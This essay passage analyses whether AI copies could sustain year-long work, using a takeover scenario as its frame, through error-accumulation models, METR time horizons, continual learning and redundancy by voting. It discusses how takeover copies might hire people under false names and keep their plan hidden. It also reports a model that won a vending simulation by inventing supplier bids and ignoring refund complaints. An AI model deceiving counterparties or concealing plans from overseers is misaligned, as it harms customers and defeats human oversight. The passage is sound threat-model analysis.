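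AI systems planning a takeover might still get a lot of human work without asking anyone to help with the takeover. While they work inside ordinary companies, employees fix the systems' mistakes, maintain their hardware and deal with suppliers. The systems could also use false names to hire contractors for jobs that looked harmless. But none of these people could check the plan as a whole, because they wouldn't know what it was.

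Most of that help would stop once people realised what was happening. Spare parts already made would last a while, but nobody can stockpile repairs or judgements about events that haven't happened yet. The copies would then have to do the missing work themselves, or pay or force people to do it while others tried to shut them down.

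## Whether errors build up over long tasks

Even copies with every skill they need could fail through small errors, because each of Karnofsky's copies works for a year.

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that the system never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting n steps right in a row is then

pⁿ

If an AI has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, it completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or 37 percent. Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 to claim that language models are doomed to go wrong in long outputs.

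The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find the number of steps a system can complete with a chosen success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
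| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long, so progress on long jobs can be much faster than short tests suggest. Both conclusions depend on the error rate staying constant and on no errors being repaired.

### How METR measures time horizons

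Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. According to a blog review, emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR offered people extra pay for speed or success and took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to the results:

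chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve. Because t is human time, an agent with a 12-hour horizon may need much less than 12 hours to work through a task of that length.

METR revised its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. In February, it first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50 percent success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for an 80 percent success rate. METR corrected its method in March, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

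The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Software can score all of them, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and resource limits are loose. A long horizon doesn't show that an agent beats people, either. In METR's original data, people succeeded on only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, but they could fail by giving up or by running out of time after eight hours, while the models failed only by submitting wrong answers.

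### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 percent horizon is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of success is

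2^(−t ÷ half-life)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate s is ln(s) ÷ ln(0.5) times the half-life:

| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the half-life |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
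| 99% | about 1/70 |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 |

Agents should therefore become reliable at tasks of a given length some time after they first complete half of them. When METR's horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that 99 percent reliability would come about four years later. In 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated from METR's revised figures that horizons were growing tenfold a year. At that pace the delay would be less than two years, although the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

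Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of smaller tasks, where failing any one means failing the whole, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. He didn't claim that the failure rate was exactly constant, or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

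### Accumulated slips or particular hard tasks

Newer models' results fit the half-life prediction badly. The table compares that prediction with the 80 percent horizon from METR's fitted curve. The first three models were tested on the original suite, and Opus 4.6 was tested on the revised one, before the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
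| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 63 min |

Opus 4.5 fails at short tasks much more often than its half-life implies, probably because some tasks are hard for it whatever their length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40 percent of tasks and 18 hours on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon over the whole set is about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80 percent horizon about 28 minutes, very close to the figures for Opus 4.5. These half-lives and proportions were chosen to fit, and others would fit too, but the example shows that errors can accumulate at a constant rate within each task even when the overall results don't follow a half-life. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote.

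In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord drops his assumption that an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task. He accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that determines how the failure rate changes. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A person with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

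METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord warns that their estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of 20. Their predictions also differ for very long tasks. In the next table, both curves pass through Opus 4.5's 50 and 80 percent horizons, while the half-life curve passes through only the 50 percent horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | Success on a 2,000-hour task |
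|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 4 minutes | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| Weibull | 2 seconds | 15% | 1 in 240,000 |
| METR's curve | 7 seconds | 22% | 3% |

METR's data provide almost no evidence about whether a copy could carry out a project that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. Two curves that agree exactly at 27 minutes and at nearly five hours can predict success rates that differ by a factor of several thousand at 2,000 hours.

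*On Economics of ASI Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if an agent's failure rate falls as it works, a fresh copy would start again at the high early rate, so replacing a copy halfway through a task would make failure more likely. But this follows only if the rate really falls within each task. If it only seems to fall because the tasks that haven't yet failed are increasingly the easy ones, a fresh copy is no more likely to fail than the one it replaces.

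*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if METR's β is below 1, the same horizon curve could come from tasks whose failure rates fall, stay constant or rise as the agent works. Repeated attempts at the same tasks give more information. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If every attempt is a coin toss, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25 percent of the time. If the agent can always do half of the tasks and never the others, both attempts succeed 50 percent of the time.

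METR's agents are somewhere between those extremes. Zhao reports a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. This is good evidence that many failures are tied to particular tasks, which extra copies of the same model would also fail.

After allowing for such differences between tasks, Zhao finds no sign that failure rates fall within a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, they seem to rise, as they would if mistakes led to further mistakes. In the newer data, they seem to rise for three of five models. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the rise appeared in none of ten models. The paper is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and its assumptions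 about the data are untested. The rise could also mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments that give an agent the same task at several lengths.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind, using a task so simple that errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

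Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the simple formula, which assumes a constant p, overestimated how well it would do.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the record, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a pattern of its own mistakes. Larger models handled long records better than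 smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in the record.

Models that reason at length before answering behaved differently. Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Another test measured the longest sum each model could do in a single turn and get right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. On the simple formula, 2,176 steps at 80 percent means one error in about 10,000 steps.

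These results weaken the idea that language models inevitably go wrong on long tasks, because a change in training that is now standard removed the worst effect. They don't show that the models could do long jobs. Adding numbers involves no surprises, and Sinha and colleagues say that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world. They also report self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including web shopping.

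### A few decisions that matter most

Most steps in a real job are less important than a few others. A report can survive a clumsy sentence, but if its writer picked the wrong year's data, everything after that choice is wrong too. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply this idea to the tokens in a model's output. They divide n tokens into k key ones, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which mostly follow from nearby text:

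chance of success ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate on the others. A 1,000-token text with a 1 percent error rate on every token would be error-free only 0.004 percent of the time. If only 90 key tokens had that error rate and the others were always right, the text would be error-free 40 percent of the time. The 90 is realistic, since one study cited in the paper found that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context.

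The chance of success still falls exponentially if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it grows more slowly and may stop growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. If it does stop, an output could get longer without becoming less reliable.

Their paper combines other people's findings and reports no new experiments. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test. The idea is plausible for a book, whose subject is settled early. A copy running a business or a takeover plot for a year would keep facing new decisions as customers, rivals or opponents reacted to it, so there is less reason to expect k to level off.

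### What failures look like after long reasoning

Long tasks may also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study led from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separate consistent mistakes from erratic ones:

error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has bias, while one whose answers change from one attempt to the next has variance. One study measured incoherence as variance divided by total error. It tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, collecting at least 30 answers to most questions.

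Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that happened to run longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but barely less accurate. The study is therefore weak evidence that errors accumulate over a long task, though it does show that failures after long reasoning tend to be erratic.

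That matters for a takeover, which needs copies to pursue one aim consistently for months. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but often less coherent on the hardest ones, so the researchers don't expect scale alone to solve the problem. However, the study tested 2025 models on tasks with well-defined answers. The researchers also worry that if developers train a system towards the wrong goal, consistent errors could dominate as the system becomes more capable.

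### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated business to measure how well models perform over simulated months. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It emails suppliers, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. These tasks are simple, but a run uses around 25 million tokens.

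Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, for five hours. But in its worst run it sold nothing. It acted as if an order had arrived before it had, couldn't stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When its account was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that broke down, usually after a small misunderstanding, and the models rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the model's memory filled up.

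The current version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a contest against other models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times Claude Opus 5's figure.

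Models can evidently run a simple business for a simulated year and make a profit, which they couldn't do reliably in early 2025. But the remaining gap doesn't measure accumulated error, because an agent that never lost track of anything could still earn little by negotiating badly. Honesty affects the score too. Opus 5 set its record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Its predecessor Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Claude models, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign that it used the deception those models had used.

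### Whether agents repair their mistakes

The strongest reply to pⁿ is that workers fix things. If an agent can find and undo its mistakes, the chance of success need not shrink towards zero. Suppose that at each step, work in good order goes wrong with probability e, and work that has gone wrong gets repaired with probability r. Over a long task, the chance that the work is in good order at any moment settles at

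r ÷ (r + e)

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step and a 10 percent chance of repairing it at each later step, the chance that its work is free of errors at the end is about 91 percent, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. This holds only if every mistake can be repaired. If each step also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a mistake that nobody can undo, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is 37 percent, however good the agent is at repairing the others.

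Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting failed subtasks. In METR's data, people succeeded half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6 percent. Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

The evidence for AI agents is less direct. The reasoning models in the running-total experiment kept working accurately after a string of wrong answers, but the test counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. The models could therefore do well without fixing earlier mistakes. Asking the other models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate self-conditioning. Hägele and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning made most models' errors slightly less erratic. They think this is probably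 because the models get better at backtracking and correcting themselves, but say the exact mechanism is unclear.

Agents probably repair visible errors much better than hidden ones. Most agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study coped well with failed tools, which usually produce an error message. But their stated confidence was a poor guide to which of their GAIA answers were wrong, and an agent that can't tell an answer is wrong has no reason to revisit it. Other copies might catch some of these errors, if they don't all miss the same ones.

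How much any of this reduces the headcount depends on how much each job relies on the others. A copy that spends a year on 2,000 separate one-hour jobs and succeeds at 80 percent of them completes 1,600. If each job depends on the one before and nobody fixes mistakes, even a copy with a 99.9 percent chance of success at each job has only a 14 percent chance of completing all 2,000. Much of the paid work that Karnofsky expects to finance more copies could consist of separate jobs. A takeover would be closer to one long series of dependent jobs, and some mistakes, such as revealing the plan, would be impossible to fix.

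## Whether copies that do not learn on the job can replace employees

A person who did 2,000 one-hour jobs in a year would usually be much better at the last hundred than at the first, while an AI copy might not improve at all. In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that this is a major reason why companies can't use AI systems as employees (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

A podcaster spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, find clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work. That would be a fair start for a new employee, but the models stayed at 5, while his human editors became very good by noticing small things about his taste and audience. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

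Models do improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the rewrites, its suggestions got better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. He could write instructions for the next session, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

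This is one person's experience with the models of 2025, in work where taste matters a lot. In a reply below the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks something else usually limits the models. In software engineering, they still failed to match people who had only three hours for a task, which he attributes to confusion and poor planning.

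### Where an AI system can keep a lesson

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience, describes the options in one formula. A system has weights θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and stored information s, such as notes. After some experience e, an update rule U produces new versions of both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Developers normally fix θ when they release a model, so anything it learns at work has to go into s.

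A copy could keep what it learns on the job in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. The largest windows held 1 to 2 million tokens in January 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers whether a window could hold an employee's first six months. At Epoch's figure of 240,000 tokens per working day, six months would take about 30 million tokens. Patel notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its window, so 30 million tokens would take nearly 10 terabytes, about 70 times as much as the model itself. Each copy with its own experience would need its own memory, which would greatly reduce the number of copies a given set of chips could run. Newer designs need less memory, and Patel doesn't think architecture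 is the main obstacle.

Written notes are much cheaper. Some tools summarise a long session so that the model can carry on, and others search a store of documents for relevant passages, which is called retrieval. But notes leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60 percent of the facts.

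Further training avoids the storage problem by changing the weights, but those weights also hold the model's older skills, which the new training can erase. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" since 1989. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training material with the new, or by training a small set of extra weights while leaving the original ones fixed, a method called LoRA. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

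AI systems also need far more examples in training than a person needs to learn. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, learns from use, but it learns only which suggestions people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. A single job at one company produces far less data. Greenblatt regards this as a difference of degree. He says AI systems learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging whether their own work went well, but are improving at both.

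A newer method, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights while it is working. S&P Global suggests that one version, TTT-E2E, may be a more viable way to learn continually over long contexts. Google has published two related designs. Titans adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning makes some of a model's layers change faster than others. A model built that way, HOPE, beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model forget a little less.

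### Whether agents get better with practice

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from a simulated bank. Tablan and colleagues gave agents 97 tasks and about 700 policy documents to search. Each task was a conversation with a customer played by another model, and the agents attempted it four times. After each attempt, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also saw the correct sequence of actions if they had failed. The agents then wrote a short rule into a store they could search during later attempts.

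| Model and feedback | Tasks solved, first attempt | Tasks solved, fourth attempt | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | no clear change | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large, success or failure only | 5 | 14 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 9 | 23 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | no clear change | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 26 | 48 | 39.7% |

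Most of what the agents learned lasted until the next attempt. With corrections, Sonnet 5 repeated 83 percent of its successes and Mistral Large repeated 65 percent. Without memory, Sonnet 5 repeated 70 percent. But four attempts are too few to show whether the gains would last for months.

The agents were also practising tasks whose answers they had already seen, although the conversation was new each time. When an agent first tried one of the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, but it did no better than it would have without memory. It had learned to handle particular cases but had not improved at a bank clerk's work in general. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks have little in common. They also work for the company that makes the memory system, ran each condition only once, and used feedback that was never wrong.

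Gains on other tests are modest. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether workplace skills transfer to other tasks and roles. Giving agents written skills raised the share of tasks they fully passed by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and one round of refinement added 5.2. However, skills refined on narrow experience often became less useful elsewhere. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues had agents extract one to three lessons from each past attempt and merge them into guidelines. A set of 191 guidelines raised the model DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion by 9.5 points on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated everyday apps. They found that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a strong model kept improving as they added guidelines.

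*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each series set in a single role. In one series, an engineer works out which bug fixes an old chip design needs, tests and applies them, then documents the faults for customers. Agents keep their notes and skills throughout and must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished 23.3 percent of the series.

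Those totals don't show whether it learned anything. An agent that passed 76 percent of the assignments it reached, and never got better or worse, would pass about the same share overall and finish about 25 percent of the series. Later assignments are meant to be harder, so an agent could learn something and still pass at a steady rate. The median gain of 5.3 points reported in *Continual Learning Exam* doesn't show whether agents learned from one assignment to the next either, because it compares one submission per assignment with two, the second made after feedback. A better test would run the same series with the agents' memory switched off.

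### What developers have claimed and released

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

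Several products now keep lessons outside the model's weights. Claude Cowork and Codex have built-in procedures for saving memories and skills, and IBM has put the guideline system that Jayaram and colleagues tested into its watsonx Orchestrate platform. OpenAI is building a system called Athena, in which agents document a company's business rules for other agents to reuse, according to a report by The Information relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. A start-up called Engram instead aims to put new knowledge into the weights, and its website describes its models as "always training". That phrase, which comes up in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on an investor's site, is a product claim without test results.

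*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that better notes and longer context windows could make this ordinary kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. The products above fit that forecast better than they fit Douglas's.

### One lesson for millions of copies

If copies can share what they learn, each one needs to learn much less for itself. A situation that one copy would meet once a year comes up about every 30 seconds among a million copies, and the lesson from the first case could help with all the later ones. Patel accepts this. He expects that AI systems which learn on the job and combine their lessons would in effect learn every job in the world, and might soon become superintelligent. On his view, counting copies as workers overstates what they can do today, but would understate what they could do once they learned as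 people do.

Sharing written notes is easy, since any number of copies can search the same store. Tablan and colleagues tested sharing between two models, Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, by giving each the rules the other had written. Sonnet 5's average success rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent. Mistral Large's rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent, well above the 17.0 percent it had reached by learning from its own corrections. But on tasks that a model had never solved alone and the other had, the other's rules let it succeed only about 31 percent of the time. Copies of a single model might do better, since the rules would come from the same model.

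Combining lessons in the model's weights is harder. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might do different jobs, then bring their lessons back to a central model that trains on them in batches. One possible method is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the original model to match the predictions of a copy that has a long session's experience in its context window. This method doesn't need an outside score for every task, but it can only pass on what the copy learned in the session. Patel says this might be working by the end of 2027.

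Many of the most important lessons at work are also of little use elsewhere. Patel gives the example of a biologist who must judge whether a dot on a slide is an immune cell or only looks like one. The answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides, so a million copies in other laboratories would gain little from her corrections. Sharing lessons among copies helps most with general skills, but Patel's complaint is mainly about knowledge of a particular company, customer or boss.

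Shared lessons can also be wrong. Suppose a correct lesson gains g each time a copy uses it, a wrong one costs l, and a fraction c of lessons are correct. Sharing pays only if

c × g > (1 − c) × l

If a wrong lesson does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, more than 80 percent of lessons must be correct for learning to help on balance. Adding copies multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so the required percentage is the same for a million copies as for one. Shared training could also make the copies more likely to fail together.

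Bad lessons are easier to remove from a model's notes than from its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that if a model retrieves harmful information from a document, someone can delete the document. A lesson spread across the weights can't be removed that way. After six months of continual learning, the model in use would also differ from the one its developers evaluated.

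### Which work depends on learning

A copy's inability to learn matters least in a stable job with a good manual, where the same cases recur and mistakes are easy to see. If the job changes slowly, developers' regular releases of new models may be frequent enough to keep up. But a good manual isn't enough by itself. On the banking test, the best models solved only about 40 percent of the tasks even when researchers put the essential documents into their instructions. Missing knowledge of the bank's rules can't fully explain the remaining failures, which supports Greenblatt's view that models often have other weaknesses.

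Learning matters much more when the work is new or an opponent is trying to make it fail. In his 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives the examples of building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years to appear, and nobody can replay the same election a thousand times to learn which decision mattered. Opponents also change their tactics, which makes old notes misleading. Developers hope that training on enough other tasks will teach models to adapt within a session, but Patel calls this an open empirical question. He also suggests that models might practise in simulations they build themselves, but considers this much more speculative because the world is far harder to simulate than a game of Go.

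A takeover would involve a lot of this kind of work. AI copies could practise breaking into computers and share what they learned, but they couldn't practise against a government that had discovered the plot. Keeping shared notes would be risky because people could read them, and putting the lessons into the weights would require control of a training system.

Patel's test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn that well in any white-collar job by 2032. A co-author of AI 2027 replied that his even-odds date was the end of 2028. A convincing experiment would put the same model in a real job for months, with and without its accumulated experience, and give it new assignments and the ordinary, sometimes mistaken feedback that employees get. The version with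 experience would have to steadily outperform the other, improve about as fast as a human recruit, and keep the skills it started with.

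## Whether extra copies can buy reliability

Even if copies never improve with experience, their owner can put several of them on the same job and combine the results. This in effect turns many unreliable workers into fewer reliable ones. The number of reliable workers depends on how the owner combines the results and how easy it is to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The calculations below assume that copies err independently, though copies of one model often fail together.

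### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers had thousands of vacuum tubes, which sometimes misfired. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether such parts could make a dependable machine. He assumed each component gives the wrong output with probability ε. In a long chain of components with no correction, the final output ends up no better than a coin toss.

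His remedy was to run three identical machines and take the majority of their outputs. If each machine is wrong with probability η, and the component that takes the vote fails with probability ε, the combined output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three machines are each wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote taken by a component that fails 1 percent of the time lowers the error rate to 3.7 percent. If the voting component fails 20 percent of the time, the error rate rises to about 22 percent. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting of this kind can keep errors under control only if the voting component fails less than one sixth of the time. Even then, the output can't be more reliable than the last component.

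Von Neumann overcame that last limit by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires and treating a signal on at least 93 percent of them as a yes. With components that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a computer with 2,500 tubes could average eight hours between errors if it had 14,000 copies of everything. Adding 25 percent more copies would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He considered this impractical with the technology of his day.

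His result shows that redundancy can overcome individual errors, which is encouraging for anyone with millions of AI copies. But this works only if the errors are fairly rare to begin with and don't coincide. He had to scramble the wires in each bundle to keep their errors independent.

### Voting, retrying and checking each step

The simplest way to combine AI copies is a majority vote. For a question with two possible answers, the result depends on whether a single copy is right more than half the time:

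| Chance that one copy is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Having more copies vote on an answer improves accuracy if each copy is usually right and reduces it if each is usually wrong. But when a question has many possible answers, the correct one can still win even if each copy is right only 40 percent of the time, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. It loses if most copies make the same mistake.

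Most jobs mix easy and hard questions, so voting among a few copies can raise accuracy while voting among many lowers it. Suppose copies are right 70 percent of the time on half of the questions and 40 percent on the rest. One copy averages 55 percent. Eleven voters average 58 percent, but 101 voters average only 51 percent because they get nearly all the hard questions wrong.

Retrying works even when a copy is usually wrong, but it needs a verifier, a test, program, model or person used to decide whether to accept an answer. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success and the verifier never makes a mistake, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

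A verifier can help much more if it checks every step instead of only the finished job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a copy gets each step right 80 percent of the time. An attempt at the whole job succeeds about once in 5 billion tries, so if a million copies each tried once and were checked only at the end, almost certainly none would succeed. If a copy can check each step and redo it until it is right, that one copy can finish the job in an average of 125 steps, including repeats.

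### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with correction at every step in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

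The MAKER system makes a separate call to a model for each move. The call includes the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. Under that strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. No call includes the full record of earlier moves, so the model can't lose track of its place in it.

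For each move, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

The formula gives the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right:

| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed (k) | Average calls per move |
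|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |

Without voting, a model that was right 99.9 percent of the time would typically make its first mistake within about a thousand moves. If the model is right 50 percent of the time or less, no lead in votes is large enough to make the result reliable in the worst case.

The cost of a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), slightly faster than the number of steps. If each answer is 99.9 percent likely to be correct, a task a thousand times longer would need a winning lead of 4 votes instead of 3. But costs grow this slowly only if each call handles a single step. If each call made 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, two calls would rarely agree on every move, and the total cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

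MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Roughly 10 percent of answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

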